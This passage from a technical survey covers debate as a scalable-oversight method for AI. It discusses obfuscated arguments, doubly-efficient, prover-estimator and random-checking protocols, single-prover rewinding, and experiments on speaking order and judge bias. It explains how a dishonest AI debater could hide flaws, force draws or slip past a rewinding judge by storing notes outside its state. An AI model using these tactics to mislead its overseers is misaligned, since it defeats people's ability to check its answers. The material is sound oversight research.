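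Honest arguments about the physics questions were long enough for this to matter. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two, and each already had about 30 claims with less than half of its tree complete. The largest disagreement over any single claim at the bottom of the tree was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%, so the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. If a critic gives each of 30 independent claims a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 29%.

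A debate is in effect a draw when each side has an argument in which the other can't find a flaw. UK AISI describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. Barnes told Filan that the team was as worried about forced draws as about dishonest wins, because debates that always end in a draw are useless.

### Could a judge recognise these arguments?

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool a judge in practice. Bob could explain that checking a proof about a primality test is far easier than factoring a huge number. Failing to find a mistake in his proof is therefore good evidence that there isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor in Alice's intervals is no evidence that they don't contain one. A judge could refuse to accept arguments like hers.

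They doubt that the physics arguments are so easy to rule out. An argument might be obfuscated if it doesn't match how the debater reached the conclusion, but an honest expert who used a shortcut also has to replace it with steps that a layperson can follow. An argument might also be obfuscated if it is long and fails when any one step is wrong, but many honest arguments are like that too. Mathematicians have also believed some incorrect proofs for years.

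A commenter proposed that Bob should start a debate about whether Alice's argument is of this suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but thought Bob's reasons might be hard to defend. An experienced physicist may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, without being able to prove it to someone who lacks that experience. The judge, and not just the other expert, needs to be able to see that the argument is suspicious.

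This is a good answer for subjects where expertise is mostly intuition, but it leaves open how often someone can build an obfuscated argument. The question came up again in the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), which restates the RSA example with many intervals, at most two of which contain a factor. A commenter noted that the liar has to spread the error thinly over many claims. This is easy with factors, but it might be recognisably difficult in most subjects, because most lies soon contradict something else.

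The reply was that weak versions are probably common. When the task is to find the best of something, Alice can offer the best answer she has found so far, knowing that more work would probably turn up a better one. Bob can usually beat her if he gets more computation, so researchers could test for this by giving each side extra resources in turn and checking whether the verdict changes. Factoring is harder to deal with because moderate extra effort gains Bob nothing until he finds a factor. Ruling out such cases would require showing that gaps this wide occur only in problems with additional structure that Bob can use. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead proposed a protocol in which Alice loses if neither side can find a flaw.

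## Proofs for debaters with limited computation

One way to stop Alice from hiding a flaw is to make her write out her whole argument and to debate only questions where Bob has time to check all of it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) turns this idea into a protocol with a proof. "Doubly efficient" means that an honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less, even if the liar has unlimited computing power.

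### Writing out every step

Their motivating example is a model that drafts long legal contracts. One bad passage can spoil a contract, and only people can say whether a passage is good. Having lawyers read an entire contract for every training example would cost far too much, so the protocol asks a person about only one step:

1. Both debaters have the same instructions for settling the question, which take *T* steps to carry out. Some steps call for a human judgement, such as whether a clause is ambiguous.
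2. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down the result of every step.
3. Bob points to a step that he says is wrong.
4. The judge checks that step, taking as given the earlier results it relies on. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Bob moves last, but this doesn't help him if Alice has been honest, because every step he could point to is right. If her answer is false, Bob carries out the instructions himself and compares his results with hers. At the first step where they differ, Alice's earlier results are correct but this one is wrong, so the judge can see the mistake without reading the rest.

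Each honest debater has to carry out the instructions once, which takes *T* steps. Keeping track of the current position multiplies the work by about log *T*, so the total is roughly *T* log *T*, or about 20 million basic operations for a million steps. A liar with a far bigger computer gains no advantage, because Bob only has to repeat a computation of known length. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, since a debater defending the right answer wins whatever the opponent does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the same approach in their 2026 protocol about faulty gates, but they counted only what the judge has to read and let the debaters compute without limit.

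Alice can also propose the solution herself. The instructions then describe how to check her solution and her justification for it. This covers any problem whose answer a person could verify by reading a long enough argument.

When the instructions call for a human judgement, the debaters predict what a person would say. Only the judge's check at the end uses a real person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on predictions may assume the models are more accurate than they are. They also leave open what happens when the judge is wrong about some of the questions.

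### Judgements that vary from person to person

People often disagree about whether a clause is ambiguous, so a more realistic version gives each judgement a probability. This brings back a problem that Irving and colleagues had left open in 2018, that of a liar who picks the random events in a computation to suit her answer. The 2023 protocol prevents this by making the debaters toss every coin together:

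1. Alice states the probability that the next result is "yes".
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.30 and 0.85 give 0.15.
3. The result is "yes" if this number is no greater than Alice's probability.
4. Bob can stop the debate at any step and challenge her probability. The judge then collects many human answers to that one question and checks whether the share of "yes" answers is close to what Alice said.

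As long as one debater's number is random, the sum is random too, so Alice can't influence the result. In one example, she reviews studies of caffeine and learning and leaves one out because she thinks three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters about that study, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them see the flaw.

Small errors in her probabilities could still add up. In a computation with a million steps, an error of one in a million at each step could change the result completely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume a limit, *K*, on how much such errors matter. With this limit, shifting every judgement's probability by at most δ shifts the probability of the final answer by less than *K*δ. The honest side's work then grows to about *K*²*T* log *T*, and the number of human answers the judge needs grows with *K*². This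 saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*.

If *K* stays fixed, the number of human answers doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it may still be too large to be practical. With *K* = 1, the constants in the written protocol give 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million answers. Proofs like this rarely aim for small constants, and a version that the researchers checked by computer uses different ones.

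### Why the recursive version fails

Doubly-efficient debate gives up an original aim of debate, which was to let a short exchange stand in for an argument that nobody could write out. The 2023 paper does include a halving version, in which Alice names the midpoint of a computation and Bob picks a half, as they did with the prime numbers. That version also takes about *T* log *T* computation, but it works only because Bob can rerun either half.

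A problem arises when Alice can choose her own sub-claims and the full argument is too long to check. Suppose she supports her claim with 99 sub-claims, each of those with 99 more, and each of those with another 99, so that the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the lowest level. In a recursive debate, Bob picks one sub-claim at each level and Alice expands only that one, so she states only 297 sub-claims.

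If exactly one claim at the bottom is false and Bob can't tell which branch contains it, he has a 1 in 99 chance of choosing correctly at each level, so his chance of reaching the false claim after three levels is 1 in 970,299. This is the simplest form of the obfuscated arguments problem. Alice states only 297 claims, but Bob has to examine nearly a million. If Alice has to write out all 970,299, Bob can find the flaw, but only if she has enough computation to write the full argument and he has enough to check it.

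### Betting against the critic's probabilities

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short exchange but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. In the July 2026 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
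3. She breaks the claim into sub-claims that together settle it.
4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim. It becomes the current claim, and they go back to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, Alice says whether Bob's probability for the last claim is too high or too low, and the judge decides whether that claim is true.

Alice is betting each time she says "too high" or "too low". Suppose Bob gives the last claim a 90% chance of being true and she says this is too high. She earns 0.9 points if the judge finds the claim false and loses 0.1 if the judge finds it true. If 90% is the right probability, her average gain is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. Alice moves last, but she gains from this on average only if Bob's probability is wrong and she knows in which direction.

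The protocol settles the earlier bets without the judge. It randomly labels the sub-claims true or false using Bob's probabilities, works out what these labels imply for the current claim, and compares the result with the probability he gave that claim earlier. Bob loses points on average if his probabilities contradict each other in the direction Alice predicted. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. The game is zero-sum throughout.

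Now suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims that all have to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the main claim is certainly false and that each sub-claim is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each a 90% chance of being true. His numbers are consistent because every random draw contains one false sub-claim. Alice can pick any of the ten, but it will be true 90% of the time, as Bob said. If she splits it into ten more, he gives each of those a 1% chance of being false, so she never finds a bet worth making.

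Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice can't tell them apart from the truth. To show that Bob can produce such probabilities with fairly little computation, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an estimator that treats all combinations as equally likely. They look for a test that Alice has enough computation to run and that reveals a difference between the estimator's probabilities and the truth. They adjust the probabilities to remove that difference, then look for another test. They prove that no such test remains after a limited number of corrections.

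Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because each correction requires the true answers. It proves that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't provide one, so training would have to find him some other way. He may also be expensive. His size grows in proportion to

q · 2<sup>3q</sup> · n · d² / η²

where *q* is the number of sub-claims per split, *n* is the length of the question, *d* is the number of rounds and η is the average reward that Alice can still gain unfairly. The factor 2<sup>3q</sup> is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten. For 99 it is more than 10<sup>89</sup>, so the protocol suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

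### Arguments that survive small errors

A dishonest Bob can use the same probabilities against a true claim. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true, but Bob says that exactly one is false and he doesn't know which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can bet that 90% is too low for one of them, but she earns only 0.1 points for being right. Bob looks the same as he did when he was honest and there was a hidden flaw.

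The protocol therefore guarantees a reward for honesty only if small errors in the sub-claims have a small effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this ρ-stability. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε and however the errors are correlated. If a claim is true only when all ten of its sub-claims are true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. If a claim needs a majority of its sub-claims to be true and two-thirds of them are, ρ is about 4.

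The bets grow by a factor of ρ each round, which stops Bob from hiding a large lie inside many small ones. Suppose ρ = 4, there are three rounds, and Bob assigns probability 0 to a true claim. In each round, he can admit the truth and take the penalty for contradicting himself, or he can spread the error over the new sub-claims. Stability means that spreading the error can shrink his largest error by at most a factor of four.

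| When Bob is caught | Size of the bet | Smallest error he can have left | Cost to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1/64 | 1 | 1/64 |
| Second round | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Third round | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Judge's decision | 1 | 1/64 | 1/64 |

Bob can delay the loss but can't reduce it, and it is larger than the 1/256 he gained by lying at the start. An honest Alice therefore earns at least 1/256 on average, even if Bob has unlimited computing power. In general, she earns at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>. She does have to know the answers to the sub-claims she uses.

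Without a stable argument, Alice can lose even when she is right and both debaters know it. The protocol gives up completeness in these cases to keep soundness.

Soundness holds only on average over a range of questions, because Bob's probabilities can be right overall and badly wrong about one question. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy in response to a fixed strategy for Alice, so he may need new probabilities if she changes hers. This makes the result a Stackelberg equilibrium.

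By the theorem, Alice answers more than a 1 − 5ε share of questions correctly in any such equilibrium, or close enough to one. If ε is 1%, that is more than 95%. But in the example with ρ = 4 and three rounds, this requires Alice to be able to answer all the sub-claims for all but about 1 question in 25,600, and her arguments to be stable equally often. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best reply. They add that Alice's average reward would show whether training had worked.

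An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the ones before it. The 2026 version instead uses each sub-claim's overall probability, as above.

### How much does this settle?

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum before this correction. Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, replied that the technical work was impressive but shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem. She also thought "avoiding obfuscation" was a misleading title.

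Barnes had always seen the difficulty as one of completeness, because a judge who ignores every suspicious argument also throws out honest ones. She said that the new protocol didn't solve the examples in the original post. She hoped for one that could determine whether the debaters would know where to find a flaw if an argument had one. Another possibility was that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, either because they are hard to build or because most things the debaters know are supported by compact, stable arguments.

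Jacob Pfau asked whether the result wasn't still a significant advance for people who had worried about soundness. The earlier advice to ignore suspicious arguments depended on somebody recognising them. Under the new scoring, debaters gain nothing by making such arguments, even if nobody recognises them. That seems to be progress, but Barnes is right that the scoring doesn't help an honest expert whose only argument is fragile.

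Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that they haven't shown whether most questions have stable arguments. They do prove that a stable version of an argument exists when enough independent evidence supports the claims at the bottom. The proof uses an old technique, correcting errors by majority vote. Applying this result requires knowing that the evidence is independent. A judge might not notice, for example, that three studies share a faulty dataset, which makes them closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

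Two other commenters questioned the assumptions about the debaters and the judge. One asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the debaters need similar abilities, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against. The other asked about a judge who systematically rates unpleasant claims as improbable. Alice could steer towards sub-claims where the judge's answers contradict each other, and Bob would then lose points either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving called this a big issue. If human judgements would lead to the wrong answer even after someone had checked every branch of the argument, checking the branches faster won't necessarily help.

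### Checking sub-claims at random

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles the same class of arguments without any betting:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If these answers don't lead to the conclusion she gave, she loses.
3. Bob works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If it is too sensitive, she loses.
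4. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters. Alice then has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
5. After *d* levels, the judge checks her answer to the last sub-claim. She wins if it is right.

Bob also makes the last move here, but it is only a random draw, which cannot count against Alice if she has answered every sub-claim correctly.

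To measure sensitivity, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He uses the weights with the smallest possible sum, which is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Bob then picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her false answers would overturn it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them, even if he doesn't know which answers are false.

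Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support the earlier claim, which needs the support of a majority. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, because removing only 16 would leave 50, which is still a majority. Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and the others a weight of 0, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues use the round figures of ρ = 4 and a 1/4 chance of picking a false answer.

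Now suppose that whether each paper supports the claim depends on a majority of 99 findings, and each finding on a majority of 99 observations. If Alice claims two-thirds support every time, Bob has at least a 1/4 chance at each level of moving from one false answer to another, so his chance of reaching a false answer at the third level is at least 1/4³, or 1/64. A single debate will usually miss the lie. After *n* debates, the chance that Bob has caught it is at least 1 − (63/64)<sup>n</sup>, which passes 99% at *n* = 293. The judge then answers 293 questions, compared with 970,299 to check the whole argument.

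An honest Alice wins all 293 debates, so a single loss shows that her answer is false. This holds for each question and any strategy she uses, because Bob always follows the same procedure. Li and colleagues therefore describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both sides. For Bob this depends on repeating the debate, because a lying Alice may win any single debate 63 times out of 64. In training, a model would therefore get only slightly less reward for lying than for telling the truth.

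Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a step in prover-estimator debate is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most ρ.

| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate | Random checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last move | Bob points to a step | Alice bets on Bob's last probability | Bob draws a sub-claim at random |
| Alice's work when honest | Write out all *T* steps | Answer the sub-claims along one path | Answer the sub-claims along one path, in each debate |
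| Bob's work when honest | Repeat all *T* steps | Give probabilities that Alice can't beat | Calculate the weights and draw |
| Main condition | The full argument is short enough to write out | The argument is stable | The argument is stable |
| Guarantee | Every question | Average over questions | Every question, after enough debates |
| Equilibrium | Dominant strategy | Stackelberg | Dominant strategy |

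### The price of fragile arguments

The number of debates depends heavily on how much room for error Alice leaves. The next table uses the same three levels of 99 sub-claims and a target of 99% detection.

| What Alice claims at each level | ρ | Chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 99 support the claim | 2.2 | 9.5% | 47 |
| 66 of 99 support the claim | 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
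| 50 of 99 support the claim | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 576,000 |
| All 99 are true, and all are needed | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | About 4.5 million |

In the last row, checking every claim at the bottom once would take less work. With a practical limit on ρ, Alice would lose immediately if she used an argument like this.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this requirement if people can only answer questions about individual claims. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker who can see the whole argument and ask *m* questions. However the checker chooses its questions, some set of bottom claims would overturn the conclusion if their answers changed, but the checker has at most an *m*/ρ<sup>d</sup> chance of asking about any of them. Unless it does, it can't tell whether the conclusion is true. Being right 99% of the time therefore takes at least 0.98 × ρ<sup>d</sup> questions,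 which is 63 for the two-thirds majority and about 951,000 when every claim is needed.

Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this result. Its judge needs to check only one step of a fragile argument, but Bob has already worked out what a person would say about all the other steps, and the lower bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. The bound also assumes that the bottom claims all concern different questions, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them.

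Li and colleagues think people should be suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgements and collapses if one of them is wrong. This suspicion is sensible when reviewing scientific literature but less helpful with contracts and software, where one misplaced comma or one bug can ruin the result. The physics arguments of 2020 were also fragile in this way. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs and save the debate for claims that rest on evidence. For other fragile arguments, somebody has to check nearly everything.

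### Does the judge need an opponent?

When Bob picks sub-claims at random, he needs only Alice's answers and the rule for combining them. An ordinary program could do Bob's job without knowing anything about the subject, so the judge may not need a second AI.

Complexity theorists have known since around 1990 that one untrusted prover can convince a judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem. The proof requires the judge to have an exact mathematical description of the computation. Nobody has such a description of human judgement, and the theorem fails for computations that consult a source whose workings nobody can inspect. Debate still works for such computations, which is one reason researchers added an opponent.

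The opponent brings assumptions of its own. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that the two models must have equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them must tell the truth. They show that Alice can manage alone if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human judgements in it are changed. One of their protocols works like this:

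1. Alice carries out the computation and records every human judgement it uses.
2. She sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that she can't alter it later.
3. She gives a cryptographic proof that the recorded judgements lead to her answer.
4. The judge picks some of the recorded judgements at random and checks them.

If her answer is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded judgements must be wrong. With ε = 5%, 40 random checks would miss all of them at most 13% of the time, and 90 checks at most 1%. Chen and colleagues think asking several people and taking the majority answer could make many tasks robust enough for this. They haven't tested which realistic tasks qualify.

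Fragile arguments are again the limit. If every judgement matters, the judge has to check them all, and Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method works for every computation of this kind. They need only one query when the answers follow a simple enough mathematical pattern, but there is little reason to expect human judgements to follow one. An honest Bob who has checked the whole argument can point the judge to the one bad step. An opponent is therefore most useful when an argument is fragile but short enough for him to check in full.

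*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes the single-prover approach more efficient by relying on the judge's control of the computer Alice runs on. The judge saves her state once she has worked out her record, asks about one entry, restores the saved state and asks about another. Alice can't adjust her second answer to fit the first because she doesn't remember the first. Rewinding replaces the cryptographic fingerprint and works even if she has unlimited computing power. It resembles questioning copies in cross-examination, except that no opponent chooses the questions.

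In a test, Guan and colleagues replaced human judgement with a digit classifier of the kind that judged the 2018 pixel debates. The largest computation consulted the classifier about 67 million times, while checking the result took about 76 queries. Checking was faster than repeating the computation only when the computation consulted the classifier more than about seven million times. For the largest computation, checking took an eighth of the time. The guarantee fails if Alice can store notes somewhere that the judge doesn't rewind, which could be a problem for a model with access to files or the internet.

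Both single-prover methods also need a complete description of the computation before they start. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check an AI system's work on tasks nobody knows how to describe this way. Li and colleagues' protocol requires less, since Alice can come up with her sub-claims during the debate, but people still have to agree in advance on how the answers to those sub-claims settle the question.

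## Measured effects of speaking last

In the models so far, the advantage of speaking last ranges from none to certain victory, depending on the rules and the judge. A few experiments have measured this advantage in actual debates. The oldest, the digit-image game from 2018, is still the cleanest because its debaters could search ahead and test their moves on the judge before making them.

### Pixels instead of arguments

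Irving and colleagues used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They first trained the judge, a small neural network, to name a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels that weren't black, and then left it unchanged. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

Both debaters saw the whole image but couldn't misreport a pixel, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixel to reveal on each turn. When the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the judge decided which of the two claimed digits better fit the revealed pixels. Without that requirement, the liar won if the judge's best guess was any of the nine wrong digits.

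The debaters chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations, mostly from the moves that have done best so far. Before each move, they ran 10,000 continuations and got the judge's verdict at the end of each. Near the end of the game, this comes close to backward induction. With 100 pixels to choose from, there are 9,120 ways to play the last two of six moves, so the search could try them all. There are about 858 billion ways to play all six, so the opening move is chosen from a tiny sample of them.

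For the version in which the liar names a false digit, Irving and colleagues played nine games per image, one for each false digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine succeeded. A liar with nine noisy attempts will sometimes win by luck, so they averaged three runs of each game. With six pixels, averaging raised the honest win rate from 87.7% to 88.9%.

### Stealing the first player's strategy

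Moving second can't hurt a perfect player in this game. Suppose the honest debater has a strategy that wins when it moves first. If it has to move second, it can follow the same strategy one step behind:

1. The liar reveals a pixel. The honest debater ignores it and reveals the strategy's opening pixel.
2. The liar reveals a second pixel. The honest debater plays the strategy's reply to the liar's first one.
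3. The liar reveals a third pixel. The honest debater plays the strategy's reply to the liar's first two.

The judge sees the same six pixels as if the honest debater had moved first and the liar had answered with those three. If the liar has already revealed the pixel that the strategy calls for, the honest debater can reveal any other pixel and treat that one as the liar's reply. The liar can use the same method.

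Under perfect play, if the honest side wins on an image when it speaks first, it also wins on that image when it speaks second. The difference between its two win rates is therefore the share of images on which the order alone decides the winner.

| Pixels | Does the liar name a digit in advance? | Honest side moves first | Honest side moves second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% | 3.0 points |
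| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% | 2.9 points |
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% | 14.1 points |
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% | 17.4 points |

Making the liar commit to a digit reduces the effect of move order from 14–17 percentage points to about 3. An uncommitted liar who moves last can choose whichever wrong digit needs only one more pixel to win, while a committed liar must use the last pixel to support a digit chosen before the game began. In the hardest setting for the honest debater, with four pixels, no commitment and the liar moving last, the honest debater won on 51.0% of images. The judge classified 48.2% of images correctly from random pixels, so debate improved on that by only 2.8 points.

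Even so, speaking last mattered much less than it does in the model with randomly scattered mistakes. In that model, if the judge is wrong at 40% of leaves, the last speaker wins nearly every debate once there are a hundred possible moves. Limited search may explain part of the gap. The judge's mistakes also had common causes. When the judge was given random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly widely over the digits, but successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule against revealing black pixels, because an honest debater could otherwise have ruled out an 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white.

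The game provides little evidence about how people would judge a debate. Debaters can't consult a person 10,000 times before each statement, and they can't use one pixel to rebut another. The stolen strategy also works only because the network never sees the order in which the pixels are revealed. A human judge would see a debater who answered every objection one turn late as evasive.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The debaters argue in ordinary language, and each may reveal only one pixel. If Alice says that a spot is the cat's green eye and Bob doesn't use his pixel to refute her, he has in effect admitted that the spot is green. Lying was extremely difficult in informal games, but these games included no controlled comparison of speaking orders.

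### What a change of order can show

In debates held in ordinary language, it is again hard to tell recency bias from last-mover advantage, and the judge may also favour whichever side appears first on the page. What an experiment varies determines which of these effects it can detect.

| Comparison | Possible causes of a difference |
|---|---|
| The same simultaneous statements, printed in the opposite order | Position bias, including recency bias |
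| A new debate with the speakers reversed | Position bias and last-mover advantage |
| Bob's win rate when he replies to Alice and when both write at once, with Bob printed last both times | Mostly last-mover advantage |
| Existing debates, sorted by who spoke last | Both effects, plus any other difference between openers and closers |

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made the first of these comparisons. Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The judge couldn't read the story but could see quotations that a program had checked. In each of three rounds, each debater wrote without seeing the other's new statement, so neither had the last word. Model judges read every debate twice, once with each debater first.

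GPT-3.5-Turbo often changed its verdict when the order changed. GPT-4-Turbo did so less often, and the human judges showed about as little position bias as GPT-4-Turbo. In these debates, GPT-4-Turbo judged correctly 76% of the time and people 88%. GPT-4-Turbo was usually less confident when its verdict depended on the order, but Khan and colleagues report that in 25% of cases it reversed its decision while staying more than 98% confident.

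The direction of the bias also varies. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most language models comparing two chatbot answers prefer the one listed first. In the debates of a study discussed below, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 leaned towards whichever side the instructions named second. Both results concern the order in which options are listed rather than the order of speaking, so neither is evidence of a last-mover advantage.

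### A comparison that could hide the effect

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debates in which both sides made their statements simultaneously with debates in which they took turns. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated 128 questions from each of nine datasets, which covered reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images, among other tasks. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models. In the turn-taking debates, Bob spoke second, so he could read Alice's latest statement before replying, and she couldn't answer his final one. The judges were about equally accurate in both formats, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the asymmetry was unimportant.

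Accuracy is the wrong measure of the effect of speaking last. Each debater defended the right answer about half the time, so any advantage for Bob would help the truth in about as many debates as it hurt. Similarly, in the digit game without a named lie, the honest side won 74.4% of six-pixel games overall, but its win rate differed by 14 points between the two orders of play. Comparing Bob's win rate in the two formats would be a much better test, especially since his statement came second on the page in both.

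In these debates, judges were also about as accurate after one round of arguments as after three, so a final reply could add little. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer, and 11 of the mistakes came from the judge's own faulty logic. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly, but a final rebuttal from either side helps little if the judge can't follow it.

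### Model judges and the closing speaker

Language models sometimes favour the side that speaks last. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge debates from debate.org, a website where two users argued opposite sides of a motion and other users voted. The debates had three to five rounds, and the winner needed a margin of more than two votes.

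The voters chose the side that spoke last in 67.5% of 6,058 debates. This doesn't isolate the effect of speaking last, because the opponent of the motion spoke last in about 78% of debates and may have had other advantages.

To test the models, Liu, Liu and He selected 1,300 debates in which each side closed half the time and the closing side won half the time. Someone who always agreed with the voters would choose the closing side in 50% of them. GPT-3.5 chose it in 63% to 67%, depending on the labels for the two sides, and GPT-4 in 53% to 55%. GPT-4 also leaned toward the closing side in a sample of 52 debates from another source.

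The models' preference for the closing side looks more like recency bias than last-mover advantage. The voters read the same unanswered closing speeches, so their votes should already reflect most of the benefit of being unanswered, and the selection balances it out. The models favoured the closing side beyond that. Voters may instead discount a new argument that appears only in a closing speech, while the models give it full credit. In that case, the models would be failing to adjust for a last-mover advantage, and the remedy would be to tell the judge which claims the opponent could not answer.

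The labels given to the two sides could affect the verdict more than the speaking order. When the sides were called "1" and "−1", GPT-3.5 chose "−1" in 409 of the 647 debates in which "1" spoke last. If an experiment always gives the closing speaker the same label, a preference for that label could easily look like a preference for the last word.

These models are now several generations old, but newer evidence also shows position bias, so the much weaker effect in GPT-4 may not mean that the problem goes away as judges improve. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests models as legal decision makers, with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 as the opposing advocates. Eight of the judge models had a significant position bias. Reversing the parties also changed particular verdicts by more than a consistent preference for one position could explain. As a check on random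 variation, the study measures how often each model repeats its usual verdict when it hears no arguments.

*When Order Matters* (2026) reports an advantage for the first speaker in a different kind of debate, where several models discuss a question in turn and the majority's final view becomes the group's answer. A strong model had more influence, and the group was more accurate, when the strong model spoke before two weaker ones rather than after them. The disadvantage of speaking last shrank as the strong model's lead in ability grew. The models had no judge to persuade, and later speakers could adopt an earlier answer, so the effect is closer to anchoring than to any advantage or disadvantage that speaking order could give a zero-sum debater.

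### Human judges

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people in every role. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. They argued about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read, supporting their claims with short quotations. Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. Then the judge, the first debater and the second debater took turns until the judge chose to stop.

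In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the second debater always gave the final speech, but nobody knew in advance which speech that would be. The two answers were assigned at random, so the debater defending the correct answer spoke last in about half the debates. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of all debates. Like the average from Kenton and colleagues, this figure can't show how much speaking last affected the outcome.

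The mistakes are more informative. The judges reported a probability for each answer after every round, so late changes of mind are visible. There were only about 24 wrong verdicts. In 8% of them (roughly two debates), the judge switched to the other answer and stopped immediately, leaving no chance for a reply. In another 25% (roughly six), the judge stopped after a single round. The first group resembles the holiday debate cut off after the passport objection, so it need not reflect a recency bias.

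In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, speaking last appeared to be a disadvantage. Each side gave three speeches, with one side opening and the other closing. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side opened and 41% when it closed. The difference was larger in the debates without any rewritten speeches, at 75% and 32%, though these figures come from only 72 judges.

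The 22-point gap that Liu and colleagues measured could come from speaking order, differences between the stories, or both. They say their design rules out confounding because the true side opened in two stories and closed in the other two. But there were only four stories, each kept the same speaking order throughout, and some were much harder than others. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72%, 66%, 51% and 29% on the four stories. Even if speaking order made no difference, splitting stories with these accuracies into two pairs would produce a gap of 8, 14 or 29 points, depending on the pairing. Running each story in both orders would have separated the two effects.

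The rules of these debates also let closing speakers reinterpret evidence but not introduce any, so a debater couldn't save a surprise for the end. Even if the first speaker did have an advantage under this rule, that wouldn't show that the last word is harmless in debates that allow new evidence in the final speeches.

### Speaking at the same time

Having both debaters speak at the same time is the simplest way to give them equal opportunities. Irving and colleagues warn that this may make the game noisier or harder to learn, because the best strategy can involve choosing at random.

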